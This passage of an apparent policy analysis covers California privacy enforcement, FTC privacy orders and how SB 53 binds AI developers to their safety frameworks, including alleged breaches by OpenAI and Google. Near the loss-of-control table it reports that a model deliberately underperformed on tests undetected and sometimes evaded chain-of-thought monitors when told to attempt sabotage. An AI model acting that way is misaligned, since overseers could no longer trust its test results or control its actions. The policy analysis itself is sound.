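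The decision directly helps only airlines. It gives everyone else little guidance about what CalOPPA requires, as Mondaq's *CalOPPA Enforcement Grounded for Now* wrote of the 2013 ruling. The state's first attempt to get a ruling on what counts as breaking a privacy policy and how to count violations failed after three and a half years of litigation because of a federal law about airfares.

### Glow and DoorDash

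Glow's app stored its users' fertility test results, sexual history and records of miscarriages and abortions. Until July 2016, anyone could ask to link to a user's account as a partner, and the app approved the request without asking the user. When someone changed a password, the app asked for the old one but never checked that it was correct. Meanwhile, Glow told users in its privacy policy and terms of use that it had designed the service to prevent unauthorized disclosure and used "industry standard security measures".

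The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) is the clearest example of the state using CalOPPA's comply-with clause. It describes Glow's failure to follow its posted policy as "negligent and material", one of the act's two state-of-mind conditions. But the CalOPPA violation was one of six grounds for a single unfair competition claim. Three other claims were brought under California's medical privacy law, which Glow would have violated even if it had promised nothing, and another under the state's false advertising law.

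Glow settled for $250,000, the maximum penalty for 100 violations at $2,500 each. It also agreed to run a documented security program and send the attorney general a yearly assessment of its privacy risks, according to Wyrick Robbins' *The California Attorney General's Settlement with Glow*. Because the company settled, no court decided whether its security promises were specific enough to enforce. Although "industry standard" is vague, a company that asks for a user's old password and then ignores it would struggle to defend itself under any reading of the phrase.

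DoorDash traded customers' names, addresses and order histories to a marketing cooperative, a group of companies that advertise to one another's customers. California alleged that DoorDash violated CalOPPA because its privacy policy didn't mention this sharing, not because it broke a promise in the policy. The state also alleged that the trade was a sale under the CCPA, so DoorDash should have let customers opt out. DoorDash paid $375,000 to settle (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with DoorDash*, 2024).

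CalOPPA cases have therefore produced a total of $625,000 in penalties, and both settlements also covered violations of other laws.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The FTC has punished many more broken privacy promises than California has, using a deception law that does not mention privacy policies. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not give out certain information, such as their income and education, without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities passed the information to marketers anyway. GeoCities settled without paying a fine, agreeing to post an accurate privacy notice and to get parents' consent before collecting information from children.

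In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found that the FTC had filed more than 150 privacy complaints since the late 1990s, or roughly ten a year, and that nearly all ended in settlements. The total includes cases about data security and children's privacy as well as broken promises. The FTC itself counted about 80 general privacy cases and more than 70 data security cases by the end of 2019. Ten cases a year is few for an agency that covers most of the American economy, but far more than three in 22 years.

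Solove and Hartzog argue that companies' lawyers read FTC settlements much as they would read court rulings, to learn what the agency will accept. If so, each case affects companies beyond the one that settles. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders, so a lawyer can see which promise a company broke and how. California did not publish its warnings, so they could not have guided other companies in this way.

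The FTC also used deception law in cases that a comply-with clause could not reach. In 2009 it charged Sears over software that Sears paid customers $10 to install. Sears told them the software would track their "online browsing", but disclosed only deep in a long license agreement that it also recorded data such as online bank statements and drug prescription records. Sears had followed its written terms, but the FTC called the practice deceptive because Sears's prominent statements would not have led customers to expect it.

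### Why a first offense usually brings an order

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deception in broad terms. The usual justification for not fining first offenders is that a company should not pay a penalty under such general language until the FTC has told it exactly what to stop doing. The FTC does that in an order, which typically lasts 20 years.

A first offender can still owe a fine immediately if it breaks a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy. Companies may also agree to fund refunds. The counseling service BetterHelp paid $7.8 million in 2023 after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with advertisers despite promising not to. The security software company Avast paid $16.5 million in 2024 over its sale of users' browsing data. But the Supreme Court weakened the agency's position in 2021 by ruling that the FTC could not use its main route to federal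 court to recover consumers' money.

The largest penalties have come from companies that were already under an order:

| Company | First order, without a fine | What the FTC later alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2011 | Told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, then did | $22.5 million (2012) |
| Facebook | 2012 | Shared users' data with apps against their settings, among other violations | $5 billion (2019) |
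| Twitter | 2011 | Used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target ads | $150 million (2022) |

Google's penalty was then the largest the FTC had obtained for violating one of its orders, but it equaled only about four hours of the company's revenue that year.

### Facebook's two settlements

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several promises to its users. Facebook had told users that they could restrict information to their friends, but apps that those friends used could also read it. It had promised not to share personal information with advertisers, but shared it anyway. It had claimed that nobody could see users' photos after they deleted their accounts, but the photos remained accessible. In December 2009 it had made public some information that users had set as private, such as their lists of friends.

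Facebook settled without paying a fine, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected privacy. Facebook also had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, set up a privacy program, and hire an outside assessor to examine the program every two years for 20 years.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Only about 270,000 people had installed the app. Most of the others were their friends, whose data Facebook had let the app collect.

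The FTC reopened its investigation and concluded that Facebook had been violating the order for years. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy settings page that friends' apps could see what users shared, but it kept giving those apps the data. In 2014 it announced that it would stop, but it let existing apps continue for another year and some favored developers for longer. The FTC also alleged that Facebook used phone numbers collected for security to target ads and misled tens of millions of users about facial recognition.

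In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. A new order required the company to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance regularly. The FTC approved the settlement three to two. The dissenters objected that it did not change the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to break its promises, and that it protected executives from liability. Facebook's share price had risen when the amount first leaked, which suggests that investors had feared worse.

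Under a comply-with clause, the state can seek a penalty the first time a company departs from its policy, without already having an order against the company. The policy then works much like an FTC order, except that the company writes it and can usually change it.

### What California enforces now

California's recent privacy cases mostly enforce the CCPA, which imposes duties regardless of what a company promises. The attorney general shares this work with the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. The table covers seven of the main settlements of 2025 and 2026. The figures for Healthline, Sling TV and Jam City come from an announcements page of the California Attorney General's Office, *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). The Lyft figure is from the same office's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026),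 the Disney figure from Data Privacy + Security Insider, and the FedEx figure from Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

| Company | Penalty | Main allegation | What the company broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthline | $1.55 million | Did not let readers opt out of targeted ads; shared data suggesting illnesses | Duty set by law |
| Sling TV | $530,000 | Made opting out of data sales confusing | Duty set by law |
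| Jam City | $1.4 million | Offered no proper opt-out in any of its 21 game apps | Duty set by law |
| Disney | $2.75 million | Offered opt-outs that did not fully work | Duty set by law |
| General Motors | $12.75 million | Sold driving data after stating that it did not | Duty set by law and its own words |
| Lyft | $1.8 million | Offered no opt-out in its app | Duty set by law |
| FedEx | Nearly $3 million | Shared visitors' data with advertisers without notice or an opt-out | Duty set by law |

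CalPrivacy also settled CCPA cases with Honda for $632,500, the clothing brand Todd Snyder for $345,178, PlayOn Sports for $1.1 million and the retailer Tractor Supply for $1.35 million, according to InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*. The agency collected $36,400 from one data broker (a company that trades in personal information) for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

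The eleven CCPA settlements come to about $27 million over two years, more than 40 times the total from CalOPPA cases since 2004. General Motors (GM) accounts for nearly half of the $27 million.

A few of these cases could fit in both categories. A company that offers an opt-out button tells customers that the button works, so Disney arguably broke a promise as well as the law. Mondaq's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement* describes the Disney case as a shift from reviewing privacy policies to reviewing how companies carry them out. But the law required Disney to honor opt-outs regardless of what its policy promised, so the state did not need to prove that the company had broken a promise.

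The GM case best illustrates how little California relies on CalOPPA. GM stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data. In clear contradiction of that policy, it sold such data on hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers from 2020 to 2024, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The brokers wanted to build driver ratings for insurers.

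The state sued GM over its false statements, but apparently not under CalOPPA. According to the law firm Finnegan, the complaint cited the CCPA, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the False Advertising Law, and the false advertising claim was that GM misled consumers with its privacy disclosures. The final judgment, published by the California Attorney General's Office, cites only the CCPA and the UCL. GM did not admit liability.

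A hacker used a former employee's login to steal student data from Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools. California then accused the company of making false statements in its privacy policy, including that its security met or exceeded legal requirements. In November 2025, Illuminate agreed to pay the state $3.25 million. The attorney general presented the case as the first under a state law on student data, and the announcement did not mention CalOPPA.

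Prosecutors probably pass over CalOPPA because they have easier options. CalOPPA requires proof of the company's state of mind, while the state can prove many CCPA violations by showing that an opt-out is missing or broken. The UCL already covers false promises as deception, with the same maximum penalty. The comply-with clause adds most when a company has broken a promise that no other law requires it to keep and that might not count as misleading. California's published cases contain no clear example of this.

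### How the state finds violations and what they cost

Regulators often acted on broken promises after outside testers or journalists had exposed them, and rarely discovered them by comparing a company's policy with its conduct. In 2016, four years before Glow settled with the state, testers at Consumer Reports found its security flaws and the company fixed them. CalPrivacy began investigating connected cars in 2023, but the attorney general and four district attorneys joined only after the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. The FTC reopened the Facebook case after newspaper reports.

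Regulators do better at finding violations that anyone can see from outside the company. California's 2025 case against Sling TV came from a 2024 sweep of streaming services, in which officials looked at how customers could opt out. The 2022 case against Sephora came from a similar sweep.

Staffing limits how many violations regulators can look for. In 2019 the FTC told Congress that it had about 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at Britain's data protection regulator. California had no dedicated privacy unit for CalOPPA's first eight years, and it filed its first case under the law in the year it created one. The attorney general's office and four district attorneys worked on the GM case, with help from CalPrivacy. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

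The GM penalty was probably large enough to matter. GM earned about $20 million nationwide from selling the data. If California's share matched its share of the US population, about 12%, GM made roughly $2.4 million there and paid more than five times that in penalties. A company with those figures would expect to lose money if it thought the chance of a penalty was above about 19%. Before 2024, GM had little reason to think the chance was that high. The FTC's similar settlement with GM included no fine. That settlement became final in January 2026, according to Thomas's *Five Lessons from California's OnStar Privacy Settlement*.

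Follow-up orders can make a second violation easier to find. DoorDash must send the attorney general yearly reports on any sale of customer data, and GM must share its privacy assessments with the state. Neither CalOPPA nor SB 53 requires regular reports to the attorney general on whether companies are following their policies. But such reports are useful only if the people writing them investigate thoroughly. Under the 2012 order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program. PwC reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, even though its report covered the two-year period in which Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

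## What AI developers have published under SB 53

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five leading American developers, all had safety policies before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the AI evaluation group METR updated in December 2025, lists them among twelve companies with such policies. Each company could use its existing policy as the framework the law requires or write a new document. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new documents and kept their old ones as voluntary policies.

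| Developer | Legal framework | Date | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, updated March 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Probably the Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | None known |
| Meta | Probably the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, April 2026 | None known |
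| xAI | Probably the Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | None known |

Anthropic and OpenAI each state which document is their legal framework. The entries for the other three companies are inferences from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies. The index lists only one current policy for each of these three. The institute could have missed a legal framework, since it gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and still graded OpenAI on the Preparedness Framework alone.

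xAI's document dates from a month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. According to the index, it doesn't define who decides whether to release a model, and it has no advisory or audit body. If xAI has published nothing later, the attorney general could argue that its framework omits topics the law requires, such as internal governance.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under SB 53. It leaves practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" to the Preparedness Framework. The new document is also the public summary of a framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice. The AI Office receives the full framework, so California holds OpenAI to a text that European officials would treat as a summary.

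OpenAI doesn't state which document served as its framework between January and May 2026. It was almost certainly the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The law already required OpenAI to publish a framework and comply with it, and METR's list includes no other OpenAI policy. If the Preparedness Framework didn't qualify, OpenAI had no qualifying framework for several months, which would itself violate the law. The answer matters because the Midas Project says OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework in February by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

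If the Preparedness Framework was the framework SB 53 required, replacing it was a material change that OpenAI had to justify publicly. The introduction to the new framework explains what the document is for, which might be enough because SB 53 sets no standard for a justification.

OpenAI's new legal framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. Like SB 53, it applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI commits to less in the legal framework. The Preparedness Framework calls for a particular class of safeguards when a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, and for safeguards even during development when a model reaches "Critical". Under the legal framework, OpenAI implements "appropriate"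 mitigations at every tier.

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in light of what competitors have released, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitors'. The legal framework has no such clause, and adding one would make little difference because the framework doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a tier.

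OpenAI still describes its releases in the terms of the voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The description of that level closely resembles tier 3 in the legal framework, but the overview mentions neither the framework nor its tiers. To check whether OpenAI kept its legally binding promises, a reader has to match the policy's levels to the framework's tiers.

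### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, making it the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary. It wanted that policy to reflect its view of what best practices should be, even where they go beyond or differ from the law.

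The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. The compliance framework defines it with figures like the statute's, while the voluntary policy uses it for extremes such as threats to human existence. The difference is a sensible reason for two sets of thresholds, but it doesn't explain why only one should be enforceable.

Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's analysis, charges that Anthropic put its detailed commitments in a document without legal force and made its binding compliance framework "vague and discretionary". On this account, the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was easy to comply with.

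The charge has independent support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. But the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy's thresholds leave out. The charge may also be overstated on weapons, since the Future of Life Institute's index describes the compliance framework's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as including required mitigations.

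SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy, even though Anthropic moved that policy outside the comply-with clause. The attorney general could sue if Anthropic published a voluntary commitment it never meant to keep, but the case would be much weaker if Anthropic had been sincere and abandoned the commitment a year later. The attorney general might instead argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework under the statute, since it too sets out protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would reply that it had designated a different document as its framework.

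### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. On 24 February 2026, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known commitment, which was to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before specified safeguards were in place. Anthropic now considers whether to pause, partly in light of what competitors are doing.

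The new policy relies more on argument and disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining the dangers its systems pose and why it decided to go ahead. It may justify a decision partly by comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. According to the index's account of version 3.2, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major role.

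Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that crossing some of the old thresholds would have required a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

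On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so that safety would not depend on the threshold judgment alone. The announcement shows how much discretion a developer has when its own finding decides whether a burdensome duty applies, though it doesn't show that the judgment was wrong.

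This is a problem for any clause that requires a company to comply with its own policies. If the pause commitment had been in Anthropic's legal framework, a prosecutor would have had to prove that a model crossed a threshold when the company's experts, who knew the model best, had concluded that it did not.

Including the commitment in the legal framework would probably not have preserved it either. Anthropic could have amended the framework to remove it, so the comply-with clause would have required Anthropic to keep the commitment only from 1 January until the amendment.

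Outside reactions to version 3.0 differed. GovAI, an AI governance research group, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better on balance than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could change the contents at any time, which left readers to rely on trust. Both descriptions seem right. Anthropic released four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

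### What the frameworks promise about loss of control

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. It is a useful test because all five companies address it and it is among SB 53's main concerns. The table relies on OpenAI's own text, on Gallagher for xAI's threshold, on Stelling and colleagues for what xAI commits to share, and on the Future of Life Institute for the rest. Google and Meta mention safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

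| Developer | Threshold | Mitigation | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two tiers: opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in key fields | A safety argument for each tier; extra measures if monitoring shows a need | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, under the voluntary policy | Risk reports, under the voluntary policy |
| OpenAI | Three tiers based on autonomy and deception, "exploratory" except for self-improvement | "Appropriate" measures; no release while risk exceeds acceptable levels | Leadership, advised by a safety group, under the voluntary policy | A report on each covered model; material changes to the framework |
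| Google | One level for stealth and awareness of its situation; two for speeding up or automating AI research | Recommended security levels and a safety case at the two research levels | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Model cards |
| Meta | A capability checkpoint, then harder tests on realistic tasks | Plans to improve detection and develop safety cases | Chief AI Officer | Disclosures that its Director of Alignment and Risk manages |
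| xAI | Lying more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Safety training and instructions to the model, not tied to the threshold | Not defined | Evaluation results |

Few of these entries would give a prosecutor much to work with. The following promises show the range:

| Promise | Could the state prove a breach? |
|---|---|
| xAI will not release a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Yes, from a test result |
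| OpenAI evaluates covered models before deployment | Yes, if it released one untested |
| OpenAI publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, from dated copies |
| OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable | Yes, if no such document exists |
| OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Only with internal records showing that OpenAI thought the risk too high |
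| A governance body at Google accepts the remaining risk before external deployment | Only if no suitable body did |
| OpenAI implements "appropriate" mitigations | Hardly ever |
| OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts | No |

The promises that are easiest to enforce mostly concern procedure. OpenAI must run tests, write down its reasons and publish its changes, but it decides what result is acceptable. These procedures still have some value, because the attorney general can demand the written justification in an investigation, and an employee who knew that OpenAI had not written one could report a violation of law.

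The no-deployment sentence looks like the strongest promise in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI decides when the condition is met. The promise would matter if, for example, OpenAI's safety staff recorded that a model's risk was unacceptable and managers released the model without adding safeguards. Even then, OpenAI could argue that the staff's view was not its final determination, because leadership can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

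xAI's threshold is the only one in the table with a simple number, and the Midas Project alleges that xAI has already broken it. A precise number can still be a lax one. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies, which gives it an argument for releasing a model that fails.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard the vaguer thresholds are to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's tier 2 for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert at long, complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). In the safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. OpenAI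 doesn't assign the model a loss-of-control tier in the overview. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably", and OpenAI would only have to apply "appropriate" mitigations either way.

OpenAI monitored Astra's tool use for misaligned behavior, both inside the company and among customers, and said this took significant computing power. It also ran an alignment test that could block internal use. OpenAI doesn't specifically commit to either precaution in its legal framework, so it could probably drop both without breaching the framework.

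### How outside assessors scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company defined the most risk it would accept. One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed it for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, which average to about 34% overall.

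The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert read the evidence, chose how to weigh it and gave a letter grade, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall, 2025 | Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
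| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | C |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | D |

The median score across all twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make their policies much stronger by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and combining the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

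Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", which makes their scores a rough guide to how enforceable a policy would be. This helps explain why Meta narrowly beat Google, which relied more on discretionary phrases. The scores measure only whether a policy describes a practice, so a company can earn credit for a threshold it has set far too high. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and a score of 34% doesn't mean a policy fails to comply with SB 53. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

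The assessments broadly agree on the ranking. They are not fully independent, however, because the institute examined frameworks under the same four headings. They also found similar weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues described mitigations for loss of control as vastly underdeveloped, with companies typically listing research directions instead of safeguards. The institute found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, and several of its reviewers thought binding authority and independent oversight were weak across the published frameworks.

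Both assessments probably make the enforceable promises look better than they are. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy and finished their assessment before OpenAI published its legal framework. The institute graded Anthropic on its voluntary and legal documents together, and OpenAI on its voluntary document. Neither assessment separately scores the legal documents of the two highest-scoring companies.

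Those companies had the most to lose from making their existing policies binding. The incentive model predicts that companies will respond to penalties by making their promises vaguer, and moving detailed promises to a voluntary document has much the same effect. Two companies are too few to confirm the prediction, and both had another reason to write a new document, since each wanted one text that would meet several laws. But OpenAI's detailed safeguards, at least, ended up in the policy that California can't directly enforce.

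SB 53 can't explain every change that weakened a company's policy, because competition was enough to weaken some policies before any statute penalized breaking them. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had also retreated from commitments to pause. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed capability thresholds from its draft policy in August 2025, a month after releasing a model that exceeded them on cyberattack tests.

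### What the new documents added

No major developer seems to have published its first framework because of SB 53. xAI came closest to having none before the law. Its first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and it published a fuller version that August, still before the law but six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. As of June 2026, four of the nine companies in the institute's index had no framework of their own: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France. SB 53 requires them to publish one only if they exceed its thresholds for computing power and revenue and do business that California can regulate.

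Anthropic's legal document included tiers for cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy did not have. OpenAI's included tiers for loss of control in general, whereas its Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement and leaves long-range autonomy as a subject for research. Both companies also committed to considering far smaller disasters than their voluntary policies address.

The clearest addition to the frameworks is coverage of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. It was probably prompted by the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to address manipulation. SB 53 doesn't mention it. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, its list of risks did not include manipulation, but the March 2026 version covers it, and so does OpenAI's framework. The EU requirement seems to have been enough to get both companies to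 write about manipulation, but not to make a firm promise. OpenAI sets out no tiers for it and describes its approach as "exploratory".

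## Alleged breaches of AI frameworks and the state's response

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Midas Project has accused OpenAI and Google of not following their own frameworks. California has not publicly sought a penalty under the act for any alleged breach. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a separate event, a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, but the complaint's caption cites only older, more general laws.

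### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. This was almost certainly the framework that California's AI safety law required the company to follow at the time. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

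The main evidence is OpenAI's own safety report on the model. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's side, writes that OpenAI said in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had written in the safety report that a high cyber rating triggers the extra safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. But the tests are only proxies, because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global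 benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A court would start with the framework's wording. If it plainly requires the safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI departed from it on the day of release. Sincerely believing its own reading would not protect OpenAI, because SB 53's requirement that companies comply with their frameworks does not depend on their state of mind. At least three outside critics found the wording clear: Zvi Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode.

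If the court found the wording ambiguous, the case would be closer. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and doing the same with a framework would favor the state. Courts are reluctant to penalize anyone who lacked fair warning that their conduct was unlawful, but OpenAI would have a weak claim to that protection because it wrote the sentence and could have corrected it before the release.

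If the court adopted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. The state would probably fail, because nobody has a reliable test for it and OpenAI's experts had concluded that the model lacked it.

If the clarification in OpenAI's safety report changed what the framework required, SB 53 also obliged OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A passage in a report on one model would not meet that requirement. OpenAI would answer that it had only explained what the framework already meant.

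The state would have a respectable case, partly because OpenAI has conceded that its wording is ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The new allegations concern the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May as its legal framework. Forlini describes it as a commitment to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four, so the commitment can cover only cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological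 and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It did not mention the tiers in the system card for any of them. Instead, it rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which by then was a separate, voluntary policy.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer legal framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This reply doesn't answer the allegation, because a promise in the legal framework is binding even if OpenAI regards that document as an explanation of the Preparedness Framework.

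If OpenAI assigned no tiers, it departed from its framework. If it assigned tiers but kept them private, it probably violated the separate duty to summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments in each model's transparency report. The attorney general could plead both violations and demand the records that would show which one occurred.

OpenAI's best defense is that it made the same assessments under different labels. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because the Critical rating it gave Astra closely resembles tier 3. It is much less plausible for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that as a category. OpenAI did publish relevant test results for Astra, including results on its ability to evade monitors, but drew no conclusion about its loss-of-control tier. OpenAI could also argue that it never firmly promised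 to use most of the loss-of-control tiers, since it called them "exploratory".

This is probably the state's strongest case under the comply-with clause, because most of the evidence is in published documents and the state would not have to prove intent. But the penalty depends on severity, and a court might see the missing tiers as a paperwork failure. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations at every tier, so placing Astra in a higher tier would not have required the company to take any particular precaution.

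### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which is probably its legal framework, commits the company to running evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap comes from comparing Deep Think with the standard model instead of with its own previous version.

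When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

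Even if that inference is right, Google may have kept its promise. The passage Gallagher quotes commits Google to running evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them. To prove that Google departed from its framework, the state would need internal records showing that it skipped the tests or ran inadequate ones.

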